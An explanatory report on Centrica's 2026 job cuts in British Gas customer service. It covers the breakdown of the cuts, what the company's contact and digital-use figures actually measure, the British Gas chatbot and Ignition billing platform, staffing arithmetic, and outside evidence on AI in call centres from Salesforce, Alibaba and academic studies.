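# Centrica's 1,300 job cuts and the role of AI in British Gas customer service

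## What Centrica announced and which jobs are included

Centrica is a British energy company, best known as the owner of British Gas, which supplies gas and electricity to about 7.45 million households and installs and repairs boilers. In June and July 2026 Centrica announced plans to cut about 1,300 roles over two years. The company said the cuts would include central departments and contractors abroad as well as the people who answer British Gas customers. Much of the press, however, reported that 1,300 British Gas call centre workers were losing their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI). Centrica's chief executive, Chris O'Shea, denied that AI was driving the cuts.

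Centrica is much larger than British Gas. Centrica's *Segmentation Update* lists three reporting divisions: Retail, Optimisation and Infrastructure. Retail sells energy and home services in the UK and Ireland, to households through its Home unit and to companies through its Business unit. Optimisation trades gas and electricity. Infrastructure holds physical assets, including stakes in nuclear power stations, a liquefied natural gas terminal and a gas storage site. Centrica says on its Retail page that the division has more than 10 million customers and over 7,000 field engineers. That total is higher than the British Gas household figure partly because Retail also includes business customers and Bord Gáis Energy, the group's Irish supplier. In its annual report, Centrica (2025) recorded growth in retail customers during 2025, but the number fell slightly in the first half of 2026.

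Most of the argument about the cuts concerns customer operations, the part of Centrica that handles household customers' enquiries by phone, message and online. Staff there might take a call about a bill that looks too high, reply to a written complaint, or set up an account for a family that has just moved house. "Call centre" is only a rough name for it, since some of the work is done in writing or after a call ends. Customer operations does not include the engineers who visit homes or the group support functions, which are central departments that serve the whole company and do not deal with customers.

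Centrica also contracts some of its work to companies outside the UK. People in these outsourced offshore roles may spend all day serving British Gas customers without ever having worked for Centrica. They are easy to miss in a count of "British Gas jobs", but they are important to the job figures.

### The June and July announcements

Centrica announced about 500 job cuts in June 2026 and about 800 more on Thursday 23 July, when it published its first-half results. The total of 1,300 therefore includes the cuts announced in June. STV News' *British Gas owner Centrica plans overhaul with 1,300 job cuts* gives both figures and the two-year timetable.

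Centrica (2026) reported the job cuts in a single line of its results release: "c.1,300 proposed role reductions underway; c.14% reduction in customer operations workforce". It listed them among the achievements of its transformation programme, a multi-year plan to cut costs and change how the company works, partly through new technology.

A role reduction removes a post from the organisation. The company may make the person in it redundant, but the person may also leave anyway or move to other work, and some posts are already empty. So 1,300 role reductions could involve many fewer than 1,300 redundancies. The word "proposed" reflects UK employment law, which requires employers to consult staff representatives before making redundancies on this scale.

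"Underway" and "proposed" seem slightly inconsistent, but both could be accurate if some posts had already gone by July, perhaps from the June batch, while Centrica was still consulting over others. The transcript of the results presentation offers some support for this (Centrica, 2026). Russell O'Brien, the chief financial officer, told analysts that redundancy costs made up part of what the company had spent on the programme between January and June. He did not link those costs to particular posts, so some may relate to people who left under earlier plans.

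O'Brien also said that most of the transformation programme will take several years, with benefits building slowly, but he put the 1,300 role reductions among the "more immediate" parts. This suggests that a good share of the posts will go early in the plan's two-year timetable.

### The make-up of the 1,300

About 500 of the 1,300 jobs, or roughly 38%, are in Centrica's own customer operations. The other 800 or so are outsourced offshore roles and posts in group support functions. Centrica's results release does not give a separate number for either group.

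O'Brien described the total in two different ways on the same morning. In his prepared remarks he referred to the "role reductions we've announced across the Group". Later, when a J.P. Morgan analyst asked about the costs and benefits of the programme, he spoke of "1,300 colleagues leaving the group". Role reductions could include vacant posts and offshore jobs held by a contractor's employees, and cutting those would not involve anyone leaving Centrica. If the total includes such roles, fewer than 1,300 Centrica employees are going. The prepared phrase deserves more weight because it matches the results release, while the other came in the middle of a long spoken answer.

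The figure also counts only the posts Centrica is removing, not the ones it is adding. A company spokesman told STV News that Centrica was recruiting more engineers and taking on 500 apprentices during the year. Eastern Eye, a British Asian newspaper, reported that the company also expected to create more jobs supporting its digital platforms. Few of these openings are likely to suit someone who has spent ten years answering billing questions in an office. But they mean that Centrica's total workforce need not shrink by the full 1,300, and O'Shea used the vaguer phrase "fewer roles overall" when speaking to investors.

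The results release does not link the 500 jobs announced in June to any department, so it is unclear whether they are the same as the roughly 500 posts in customer operations. The total divides into 500 and 800 by date of announcement, and into about 500 and about 800 by kind of work. This may well be more than a coincidence, though round numbers do sometimes match by chance. If the June cuts included some central staff or offshore contractors, some of the 800 jobs announced in July must be customer operations posts.

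The breakdown of the 1,300 is the same in either case, but what was new in July differs. If the 500 cuts from June were exactly the customer operations posts, then Centrica announced no new cuts among its own customer service staff on 23 July, the day British Gas call centres were in the headlines.

The cuts are associated with sites in Glasgow, Edinburgh, Cardiff, Leicester, Stockport and Leeds. The results release does not list the sites or give the number of posts affected at each, so the effect on any one city is hard to judge. Five hundred posts across six sites would average just over 80 per site, but the spread is unlikely to be even, and some of the posts at these sites may belong to group support rather than customer operations.

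### How the headlines differed from the company's wording

Some of the coverage was accurate. Reuters' *British Gas owner Centrica to cut 1,300 jobs* (2026) names the right employer and does not specify the type of job. *British Gas Cuts 1,300 Contact Centre Jobs*, from the customer service trade site CXM, wrongly names British Gas as the employer and describes all the roles as contact centre jobs.

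That version is wrong about the group support posts, which are not contact centre jobs. If the offshore workers answer British Gas customers, as seems likely, they do work in contact centres, though not ones that British Gas runs. Counting their jobs, the number of contact centre jobs being cut is more than 500 but less than 1,300. Most British readers probably took the headline to mean jobs held by people in Britain who work for British Gas and answer its phones, and at most about 500 of those are being cut.

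Charlotte Brumpton-Childs, national secretary of the GMB union, accused British Gas of "slashing hundreds of human jobs" in a statement that CXM quoted. "Hundreds" is right for the company's own customer service staff, and describes the cuts to that group more accurately than the headline above her statement.

Centrica contributed to the confusion. The one line on the cuts in its results release separated the 1,300 from the cut in customer operations with only a semicolon, so a hurried reader could easily take them for the same thing. O'Shea's speech to investors had the same effect. He said that most customers now serve themselves through the app and that contact per customer had fallen by 20% in a year, then immediately added, "That's allowing us to reshape our business". Fewer calls could plausibly explain cutting call-handling jobs, in Cardiff or abroad, but are a poor reason for cutting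 central departments that never took calls. STV News reported a separate motive for those cuts, which was to make the group support functions more efficient. The company usually presented an explanation for part of the 1,300 as though it covered all of them, and much of the press did the same.

### The 14% figure

Centrica also gave the reduction as about 14% of its customer operations workforce, which should help check the job figures. If 500 jobs are 14% of that workforce, it has about 3,600 people. If 1,300 jobs are 14%, it has about 9,300, which would make it larger than Centrica's force of roughly 7,000 field engineers.

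The results release does not specify which posts make up the 14%. Its punctuation also allows the reading that customer operations had already shrunk by 14% before July and that the 1,300 cuts would be additional. STV News is clearer and says the cuts "will lead to" the reduction, so at least part of it was still to come. It applies the percentage to the customer operations posts and offshore roles together, then lists the group support functions as an addition.

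If STV News is right, neither of the simple sums works. Five hundred is too few, because the offshore roles count as well, and 1,300 is too many, because group support does not. The implied workforce is

(500 + offshore roles cut) ÷ 0.14

and the number of offshore roles lies somewhere between nought and 800. The table works through the range. The offshore numbers in it are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them.

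| Offshore roles cut (assumed) | Group support roles cut | Posts counted in the 14% | Implied customer operations workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 500 | about 3,600 |
| 200 | 600 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 400 | 400 | 900 | about 6,400 |
| 600 | 200 | 1,100 | about 7,900 |
| 800 | 0 | 1,300 | about 9,300 |

Every 100 offshore roles add about 700 people to the implied workforce. The true figure lies between the top and bottom rows, since Centrica is cutting at least some roles of each kind. Rounding adds more uncertainty, because "about 14%" could be anything from 13.5% to 14.5%. With that range, 900 lost posts would imply a workforce of roughly 6,200 to 6,700.

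Centrica's annual report is of limited help in finding how many people work in customer operations, and so which row fits. UK company accounts give the average number of people a company employs, and an overseas contractor's staff appear in the contractor's accounts. If Centrica counted offshore workers among the posts it is cutting, it presumably also counted them in the workforce it is cutting from, so a total for its own employees would be too low. The base date also matters, because a percentage measured from the end of 2025 would differ from one measured in July, after some people had left.

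Centrica's documents do not establish how many people work in customer operations or how many of the job cuts are overseas. The company could clarify both by publishing the number of offshore roles it is cutting. Until then, the 14% can safely be used only as Centrica's figure for the overall reduction in people who deal with its household customers. An adviser in Cardiff could face a risk of job loss well above or well below 14%, depending on how the cuts are divided between Centrica's staff and its contractors.

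### The November cuts

Four months later, on 20 November 2026, Sky News reported that Centrica would cut about 200 jobs in a restructuring of its customer service division, as part of a cost-cutting programme. The Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ relayed the story the same day in *Британская газовая компания Centrica уволит сотни сотрудников, сообщает Sky News* (2026), adding that Centrica had announced 1,300 cuts earlier in the year.

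BRFM, a local radio station in Kent, was more specific about where the cuts fall in its headline, *British Gas owner Centrica cuts hundreds of jobs in Business unit* (2026). The capitalised "Business" most likely means the part of Retail that sells energy to companies. The two descriptions are compatible, since a division that supplies shops and factories also needs people to answer customers' questions. But in that case the 200 would handle business accounts and fall outside customer operations, which deals with households.

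The 200 cuts appear to come on top of the 1,300, but this is not certain. The word "already" in the ПРАЙМ report suggests a new round, as does the location, because everything Centrica published in July about customer service staff concerned customer operations. O'Brien also told analysts in July to expect spending on the transformation programme to rise in the second half of the year, and said the company was doing everything it could to speed up its savings. New cuts in November would be consistent with those statements.

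However, the 200 cuts reported in November could be part of the 1,300 announced in July, which covered the whole group over two years. Neither ПРАЙМ nor the BRFM headline rules this out. Companies often announce a single total for such a plan and then apply it one department at a time, and each department's share makes the news when staff hear about it. The 200 are probably additional, which would bring the year's total to about 1,500, but 1,300 is still the only total Centrica has put in its results.

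## How fewer customer contacts become fewer staff

Centrica's case for cutting customer operations is based on the 20% fall in contact per customer, the average number of times a customer gets in touch in a given period. "That means less people that need to serve a customer," O'Brien told analysts at Centrica's July presentation. He is right in principle, but the size of the reduction depends on which contacts have gone, how long the remaining ones take, and what Centrica counts as a contact.

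### One disputed bill

Suppose a British Gas customer expects an electricity bill of about £180 in January and gets one for £310. She will probably open the app or the website before she phones anyone. When Centrica chose its present billing system, Industrial News' *Centrica to transfer 7 million accounts to new customer experience platform* reported that customers would be able to see their energy use and account history, make payments, and raise queries about inaccurate bills online. If she finds that the bill relied on an estimated meter reading, she can send in the real one, which may resolve the problem. Settling a matter this way, without a member of staff, is digital self-service.

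A customer who still thinks her bill is wrong can ask a chatbot. British Gas's public notice *How we use Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, last updated in June 2026, lists billing, prepayment, frequently asked questions and help with managing an account as the subjects its AI deals with. The AI can use her tariff, billing data and meter readings, but British Gas does not give it her name, address or bank details. The company also uses AI in its automated phone system, so she may not reach a person straight away if she calls.

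Centrica uses Webex, Cisco's set of communication tools, to move some callers from the phone to text messages or WhatsApp. According to Webex's *How Centrica embraced digital channels to deliver a better customer experience*, the context of the enquiry moves with them, so they should not have to repeat it. Webex says 5% of customers choose WhatsApp.

To reach a member of staff, the customer types or says "connect me to a person" or "I want to speak to an advisor", which works only during customer support hours. British Gas does not list any problems that the AI must pass to staff unprompted, so asking is the only documented way to reach a person. The company says that AI makes no final decisions about accounts, so if the bill really is £130 too high, an adviser or ordinary billing software has to correct it.

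The customer may have tried the app, the chatbot and the phone system before an adviser answers. Depending on Centrica's rules, this single problem could count as one, two or three contacts. If the adviser's correction does not go through, the customer will ring again in February.

### What the AI tools can do

The fullest account of the chatbot is in *Responsible AI* by PwC, the accountancy and consulting firm that Centrica hired to test its rules for using AI. PwC describes a "free text virtual agent" that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Older chatbots offer a menu and return prepared answers, while this one lets customers write whatever they like and composes a reply. It can therefore handle an oddly worded question about a bill, but it can also make things up.

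PwC and Centrica tried to catch such failures by "red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They invented customers and situations that might lead the chatbot to give wrong answers or leak data, then designed controls to prevent these failures. PwC calls the results impressive, reporting very accurate responses, a satisfaction score of 4.7 out of 5, and "a high number of queries" resolved without being passed to staff.

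However, PwC doesn't give the total number of queries, so the resolution rate is unknown. Ten thousand resolved queries would be excellent out of 12,000 but poor out of 100,000. The satisfaction score is also hard to interpret without knowing who answered the survey, since customers who gave up halfway through a query may never have seen it. PwC was describing its own work for a client, so it had reason to choose flattering numbers.

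PwC also writes that Centrica's framework keeps a human "always in the loop". This probably means that staff monitor the system and take over some conversations, since the chatbot would resolve nothing on its own if an adviser had to read each reply before it went out. British Gas warns that its AI may give incorrect or incomplete answers, and suggests that customers ask a person to check them.

Much less is public about the AI on the phone line. British Gas refers to calls that "an AI agent" handles, which suggests something more capable than a keypad menu. It publishes no figures on how many calls the agent completes. Customers can opt out by "not continuing" with such a call, but this leaves little choice for people who rang because they cannot use the app.

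Centrica has other AI tools that customers never see. PwC mentions conversational AI that supports contact centre staff, but doesn't explain what it does for them. Tools of this type usually find information or suggest replies while an adviser is talking to a customer. They don't change the number of contacts, but they may shorten each one. Researchers have measured this effect in trials at other companies. In its results for 2025, Centrica (2026) said that AI and data analysis also help it find and fix the causes of "process failure". A program that spots a pattern of wrong bills, for example, could prevent thousands of calls.

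### Ignition, the billing platform

These tools are of little use if the account data are wrong. Between 2021 and 2025 Centrica moved its British Gas households to Ignition, a billing and customer service platform made by the software company ENSEK. Centrica had already used Ignition for British Gas Evolve, a low-cost online brand, so about 250,000 customers were on it when the move began, according to Current±'s *Centrica to transfer 7 million customers to ENSEK's Ignition platform*. When it signed the deal, Centrica wrote that the platform underpinned its aim of becoming one of the cheapest suppliers to run. It bought ENSEK in 2024, by which time most customers had moved, according to Energy Live News' *British Gas owner's new acquisition to migrate all customers to new platform*.

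O'Shea told investors in July 2025 that the household migration was complete. He said it covered a quarter of the UK's households and was the largest migration of its kind in the world (Centrica, 2025). About 7.5 million households moved off an older system from the German software company SAP. Centrica had designed its use of that system around energy accounts, then added its boiler and home repair customers. Those customers were still on it in 2025, and Centrica planned to switch it off at the end of 2026. Paying for both systems in the meantime accounted for £9 of the £97 cost per energy customer.

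The £310 bill shows why the platform matters. The charge for electricity is

(closing meter reading − opening meter reading) × price per unit + standing charge

and the balance also depends on what the customer has already paid. If the closing reading is an estimate that is 500 units too high, at a price of, say, 26p a unit, the bill is £130 too high. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the reading, the meter's identity, the tariff and the payments. When these sit in separate systems that disagree, the app can show only one version, which may be the wrong one. An adviser then has to open several screens and work out which to believe, and the customer has no choice but to ring.

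With one shared record, a corrected reading can update the bill, the balance in the app and the data available to the chatbot together. ENSEK advertises Ignition as offering a single data source for customer care, billing and "market operations" (the exchange of meter and switching data with the rest of the industry), along with live balances and self-service portals to reduce inbound contacts. This is a sales description, but the logic is sound, because customers can only do for themselves what the system can do reliably without an adviser.

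Shared data must also be accurate, since an error in a single record reaches every channel. BFY Group's *Identifying a ~£1m cost avoidance opportunity in a large supplier's customer migration* describes how the consultancy compared an unnamed large supplier's records with the industry's meter data. It found about 850,000 mismatches to fix before the supplier could move its customers, and about 250,000 meters that were unfit for billing. Leaving the mismatches alone would have risked failed transfers and inaccurate bills.

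British Gas's business arm installed a new billing system in March 2014 and left tens of thousands of customers with late or wrong bills. It agreed to pay £9.5 million, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *British Gas Business to pay £9.5 million for customer service failings*. The household migration seems to have gone far better, but billing remains a weakness. Citizens Advice's *British Gas customer service* (2026) gave the supplier 2.0 out of 5 for billing and metering for April to June 2026, a year after the migration ended.

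### What the 90% and 20% figures measure

Nearly every account of the July cuts included two figures, that about 90% of customers use digital channels and that customer contact has fallen by 20%. Between them, reporters and Centrica executives have used these figures for five different measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Centrica's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a digital channel first | Customers who start online, whatever they do next | About or over 90% |
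| Using self-service | Customers who settle matters without staff | "Most" |
| Settled without staff | Enquiries, not customers | None given |
| Calls | Phone calls only | Down 20% |
| Contact per customer | Average number of times a customer gets in touch | Down 20% in a year |

O'Shea's own words support only the narrowest reading of the 90% figure. CXM quotes him as saying that "over 90% of our customers actually use digital channels in the first instance". The phrase "in the first instance" is crucial because it limits the claim to where customers start. AGCC, the Aberdeen and Grampian chamber of commerce, quotes the same remark as "about 90%", but that small difference matters less than how other outlets reported the rest of the sentence.

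Later in its article, CXM restated the figure as nine in ten enquiries going through digital channels instead of by phone. That is a different claim, because some customers get in touch far more than others. If 90 out of 100 customers make one enquiry each online and the other ten phone five times each, 90% of customers use digital channels, but 50 of the 140 enquiries, more than a third, come in by phone.

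AJ Bell's *Centrica half-year profit falls short and lowers Energy 2027 outlook* (2026) attributes another version of the figure to the company, with around 90% of customers "now using digital self-serve channels". Customers can use a self-service channel without getting an answer from it. Suppose two suppliers each have 100 customers with a question about a bill, and at both, 90 try the app first and ten ring. If the first supplier's app settles 80 of the questions, the other ten app users also ring, and its advisers take 20 calls. If the second supplier's app settles only ten, its advisers take 90 calls. Both companies could truthfully say that 90% of their customers go digital first, but the second needs more than four times as many people on the phones.

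The figure is also a poor guide to what customers prefer. O'Shea's remark was about digital channels, and customers can use most of these without talking to an AI, for example to pay a bill in the app. Yet Eastern Eye's *British Gas cuts 1,300 jobs as customers abandon call centres* reported that customers were increasingly choosing AI-powered support over speaking to staff. The story by Mangalam (2026) on the technology site Digital Trends ran under a headline that humans "actually prefer talking to an AI than a support person".

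People also start online for reasons other than preference, such as needing help at ten at night or expecting a long wait on the phone. Centrica's customers had some reason to expect one, since Cisco's *How Webex Connect enables seamless customer experience across digital channels* (2025) lists long queues at peak hours among the problems behind the messaging project. To find out what customers prefer, Centrica would have to offer them an adviser and a chatbot with equally short waits and see which they picked.

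The 20% figure is much more relevant to staffing, but it is unclear what it measures. O'Shea told reporters that calls had fallen by 20%, while he and O'Brien told investors that contact per customer had fallen by that amount. Both may be true, or O'Shea may have been using "calls" loosely. The difference matters because a customer who sends a WhatsApp message instead of ringing makes one fewer call but the same number of contacts.

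O'Shea said in 2025 that British Gas Energy had received more than 18 million contacts in 2024. That is about 2.4 for each of its roughly 7.5 million households, or slightly less, since the total included business customers. A 20% fall would remove around 3.6 million contacts a year and bring the average to about 1.9. These estimates are rough because the 20% compares 2026 with 2025, while the 18 million is from 2024.

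Neither man defined a contact in the July presentation, and it is unclear whether a chatbot conversation counts as one. If it does, customers are asking fewer questions or finding the answers in the app. If chatbot conversations are excluded, some of the 20% fall may come from customers who have just as many questions but now ask the chatbot. Either way, British Gas would need fewer advisers.

Some of the 20% fall may also be the end of a temporary rise in contacts. The 20% is probably measured against the first half of 2025, when Centrica finished moving households to Ignition. Large migrations tend to generate extra queries, as people ask about new account numbers or unfamiliar bills. Centrica has not published monthly contact figures that would show whether this happened.

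### From contacts to staff

Call centre planners turn contacts into posts with a simple formula:

staff needed = contacts × average handling time ÷ (paid hours per person × share of those hours spent handling contacts)

The top line is the workload in hours. Average handling time is the mean staff time per contact, including work after the call, such as writing notes or correcting an account. The bottom line is the hours one employee spends handling contacts. This is well below paid hours because advisers also have holidays, training, breaks and quiet spells between calls.

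Suppose a team receives 100,000 contacts a week and each takes 12 minutes, for a total of 20,000 hours of work. If each adviser works 35 hours a week and spends 60% of that time, or 21 hours, handling contacts, the team needs about 952 advisers. If contacts then fall by 20% and nothing else changes, the workload also falls by 20% and the team needs about 762.

Something else probably will change, because the contacts that disappear first are usually the easy ones. The app can give a balance or take a meter reading, but it is less likely to sort out a bill in the name of someone who has died. Centrica expects this too, and in its results for 2025 it said that the changes would leave staff free for "more complex cases". So let the average for the remaining contacts rise by 7.5%, from 12 minutes to 12.9. The workload is now 17,200 hours and the team needs about 819 people:

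0.80 × 1.075 = 0.86

which is a reduction of 14%.

The 14% result matches Centrica's planned cut to its customer operations workforce only because the assumed 7.5% was chosen to produce it, so the match proves nothing. Centrica has not published its average handling time, and other assumptions give very different answers for the same 20% fall in contacts.

| Change in average handling time (assumed) | Change in workload |
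|---|---|
| 5% shorter | down 24% |
| No change | down 20% |
| 7.5% longer | down 14% |
| 15% longer | down 8% |
| 25% longer | no change |

In the last row, a fifth of the contacts have gone and the company can't spare a single adviser.

For a 20% drop in contacts to cut the workload by 14%, the contacts that went away must have taken 8.4 minutes each on average, or 70% as long as a typical contact (20% × 0.7 = 14%). The saving would be smaller if they were mostly balance checks, which are shorter than that, and larger if many were long arguments about wrong bills.

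It is hard to guess whether handling time at British Gas will rise or fall. Harder cases push it up, but Ignition should save advisers from hunting through several systems, and AI support may save them more time. In Centrica's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025*, O'Shea listed "problems sorted faster" among the results of using technology and AI, but the report gives no figure for this. Messaging complicates the estimate further because an adviser can answer three WhatsApp conversations at once but only one phone call, so a 15-minute exchange of messages might use five minutes of staff time.

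The formula also uses averages, but calls do not arrive evenly. A supplier needs enough staff for a cold Monday in January, even if some of them have little to do on a Thursday in June. If the number of contacts drops mainly in quiet periods, the company saves less than the annual drop would suggest.

A lighter workload also does not oblige a company to cut jobs. Centrica could have kept the same number of advisers and let them spend a smaller share of their time on calls, which would have reduced waiting times, or it could have given each caller longer. Fewer contacts allow a company to run the service to the same standard with fewer people, but O'Brien's remark leaves out the managers' decision about whether to take the benefit as lower costs or better service.

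O'Shea said in February that Centrica aimed to cut customer contact further, by "at least 30 per cent", according to the transcript from Centrica (2026). With the same assumed 7.5% rise in handling time, a 30% fall in contacts would reduce the workload by about 25%. Centrica also has a 40% target for digital channels, but it has described this in two incompatible ways. In its written results, the company says it is "expanding the use of digital channels by 40%", while O'Shea spoke of "a further 40 per cent of customer contact" going through them. If half of all contacts were digital today, the written version would raise the digital share to 70%, leaving 30% for phone staff, and O'Shea's version would raise it to 90%, leaving 10%.

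### Preventing a wrong bill and explaining one

O'Shea introduced the 30% target by saying that Centrica wanted to give customers "fewer reasons to contact us". Handling more contacts digitally was a separate aim. The distinction is a good one, but it makes no difference to the staffing formula, because advisers receive one fewer call whether British Gas prevents the £310 bill or has a chatbot explain it.

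The two differ for the customer. If the company notices that the estimated reading is far too high and corrects it before sending the bill, she pays £180 and never thinks about it. If the bill goes out uncorrected, she has to notice the error, look for an explanation and persuade someone to fix it. The chatbot may help her do this quickly, or it may wrongly tell her that the bill is correct. If she believes it and pays, she is £130 worse off, and the company could record her enquiry as one that AI settled without staff.

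Many contacts fall between these cases. O'Shea's favourite example in 2025 was moving house. He said that Centrica had made the process too difficult, which led to unnecessary contact, and that it was now working to automate nearly all of it. Customers who move will still need to get in touch, but Centrica can remove the phone call, along with any second call about a final bill sent to the wrong address.

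AI can also help prevent the problems that lead customers to make contact. AGCC quotes a passage from Centrica's half-year report in which the company said it was addressing "the root causes of customer contact", with support from AI tools. An AI system that finds faulty bills and a chatbot that answers questions about them can both reduce the need for advisers, which is one reason the dispute over whether AI caused the cuts is hard to settle.

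The difference also matters for the remaining staff. Once Centrica has corrected a faulty process, the calls it caused should not return. But calls that a chatbot has handled can come back quickly if it starts giving bad answers, or if energy prices jump and worried customers insist on speaking to someone. A smaller team would then have to answer them. Centrica has not published how much of the 20% fall came from fewer mistakes and how much from automated answers, so it is hard to judge how likely such a return is.

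## What AI has done in other call centres

Centrica has published too little to show how much work its AI tools save. Salesforce and Klarna, which use AI heavily in customer service, have published more, and researchers have measured what happens when support staff get help from AI. The effect on staffing depends on whether the AI answers the customer, advises the person who is answering, or does the paperwork afterwards.

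An AI that answers customers reduces the number of contacts that reach staff, mostly by handling the easier ones. A wrong answer can make a customer contact the company again.

An AI that advises staff mainly shortens each contact, though good suggestions might also prevent some repeat contacts. Staff can send a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it.

Software also saves time by doing paperwork. If a 12-minute call includes two minutes of writing notes and updating the account, software that halves those two minutes saves about 8% of the staff time. The customer won't notice unless the notes are wrong and the next adviser relies on them.

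The evidence is strongest for AI tools that advise staff, because a company can give a tool to some staff and compare them with the rest. Most figures on chatbots come from companies that sell or use them.

### Trials of AI that advises staff

The best-known study predates the current generation of AI. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) followed 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large seller of business software. The company introduced a tool that suggested replies using GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released before ChatGPT. Agents got the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who were still waiting.

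*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test with Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. For four weeks in January and February 2024, Alibaba gave an AI assistant to 2,895 randomly chosen agents and withheld it from 3,045 others. All had been in the job for less than a year. They handled chats about refunds, returns and deliveries that a chatbot had failed to settle. The assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it.

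| Outcome | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Chats 1.1% shorter, with 7.9% less time to identify the problem |
| Resolution | Slightly more chats resolved | No change in customers returning with the same problem within three days |
| Satisfaction | Little change on average | Ratings up 0.04 points on a five-point scale |
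| Weaker staff | 30% more issues resolved per hour | Largest gains in ratings |
| Strongest staff | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality | Lower ratings and more repeat contacts |

Because its agents resolved 15% more issues per hour, the software company could have handled the same number of issues with about 13% fewer agent hours (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87). But part of the gain came from agents handling more chats at once, which an adviser on the phone can't do.

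At Alibaba, the AI assistant cut about five seconds from an average chat of nearly eight minutes. The staff time saved per chat was even less, because agents there usually had two or three chats open at once.

One reason for the gap is that many Alibaba agents ignored the assistant. They used its suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and 18% of agents never used it. Ni and colleagues estimate that actually using it shortened chats by 4.1%, or about 19 seconds, which is still far below the gain at the software company.

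The work itself probably explains most of the rest. Alibaba's agents follow standard procedures and already had a searchable library of replies, so the AI had less to add. They also spend about 260 seconds of the average 466-second chat waiting for customers to reply, and a tool on the agent's screen can do little to shorten that. Technical faults in business software take longer to work out, so good advice can help more. British Gas advisers do both routine work, such as setting up an account for a new tenant, and more complicated work, such as sorting out a year of estimated bills.

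Both studies found that AI advice helps weaker staff most. At the software company, it also helped newer staff most, and agents with two months' experience who used the tool performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because during outages, when the suggestions stopped, those who had used it were still more productive than before they got it. New staff were also less likely to quit.

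The best agents have less to learn from an AI assistant, and its prompts may interrupt them. At Alibaba, top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. A company that cuts jobs and keeps mainly its best advisers should therefore expect less benefit from a tool like this than the averages suggest.

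Neither study shows that AI advice leads to job cuts. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study was not designed to measure employment, and that a company could hire more beginners if AI makes them more productive.

At Alibaba, customers came back with the same problem within three days after 38% of chats, and giving agents the AI assistant made no difference to this. Yet customers gave slightly higher ratings to the agents who had it. Customers can evidently be happier with a chat even when it is no more likely to solve their problem, and only about 15% of chats received a rating. These are good reasons to be cautious when a company offers a satisfaction score as proof that its AI works.

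Ni and colleagues cite a field study by Zhang and Narayandas (2026), which also found that AI suggestions sped up replies in online chats. The suggestions improved customers' mood too, and the size of both effects varied with what the customer wanted.

The first version of the software company study, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues released in April 2023, covered 5,179 agents and reported an average gain of 14%, and 34% for novices. Their 2024 revision and the version published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025 both put the average gain at 15%. This study and the Alibaba trial both tested tools that are old by the standards of late 2026, and a current tool might save more time. But in both workplaces, which were very different, weaker staff gained the most and the best staff's work lost some quality.

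### Paperwork after the contact

Public evidence on AI that does paperwork is much weaker and comes largely from sellers and their clients. A company press release, *Smarsh Scales Salesforce's Agentforce After Delivering Strong Customer Support Results* (2026), describes two AI systems at Smarsh, a software company. One answers customers, and the other, Emmy, handles internal workflow for the support team and reportedly saves the team more than seven hours per case.

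Seven hours is a large saving, but a support case with that much administration is a long technical investigation, very different from a billing call. If an adviser spends two minutes writing notes after a billing call, automating the notes can save at most two minutes.

Some call centre work doesn't need a language model. Bacudo (2026), in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*, describes a home security company that instructed its AI to send customers a satisfaction survey after every contact. According to critics of the system, the AI sometimes failed to send it. The company and Salesforce, which had supplied the AI, then switched to a fixed rule that sends the survey automatically. Salesforce said that mixing AI with fixed rules is deliberate and standard in the industry. That seems fair, but some of the savings companies attribute to AI may therefore come from ordinary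 automation that they could have installed years ago.

### Salesforce and the 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce sells software that companies use to keep track of their customers, and Agentforce, an AI system that answers customers' questions. In early 2025 it started using Agentforce on its own help site. It has since used its support department to advertise the product, which is a reason for caution about its figures.

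In September 2025 Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on a podcast that he had cut its support team from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reported the remark and Benioff's claim that AI and human agents had each handled about 1.5 million enquiries, with nearly identical satisfaction scores.

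Salesforce soon softened its account. In a statement quoted in VCPost's *Salesforce Workforce Shrinks as Marc Benioff Credits AI for Handling Support Calls* (2025), it said that Agentforce had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to fill vacancies for support engineers, and that it had moved "hundreds" of employees to other departments. By February 2026 it was denying the layoffs. A spokesperson told Bacudo that Salesforce "did not lay off 4,000 employees" and had not replaced 4,000 roles with AI, and attributed the change to redeployment, unfilled vacancies and natural attrition.

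Most of these statements are consistent, because Benioff was counting posts and the spokesperson was describing how people left them. The support team could be 4,000 smaller without that many layoffs. The denial that AI replaced the roles is much harder to accept, because Benioff said he needed fewer people now that AI was handling half the enquiries, and the company itself attributed its unfilled vacancies to Agentforce.

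Redeployment also accounts for fewer of the lost posts than Salesforce implies. Even if "hundreds" means 900 people, that is under a quarter of 4,000, so more than 3,000 posts must have gone in other ways. Joe Inzerillo, the chief digital officer, said in the BBC's *Will AI mean the end of call centres?* that "a very large percentage" of the people affected had moved to other work around customer service, which is hard to reconcile with "hundreds". March (2025) reported in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles* that Benioff had written of "thousands" of redeployed employees, but he was referring to the whole company.

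Benioff said that the "same interactions are still happening", half of them with AI, while Salesforce said that its support cases had declined. Both can be true if only interactions that reach a person count as "cases". It is similarly unclear whether Centrica's 20% fall in contact per customer includes contact handled by AI.

Salesforce has since extended its use of AI. In April 2026 Salesforce (2026) wrote that Agentforce had resolved 63% of 2.6 million conversations, but did not explain how it decides that a conversation is resolved. The other 37% is about 960,000 conversations. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reports that a month later the AI had handled 4 million enquiries, twice as many as human agents had.

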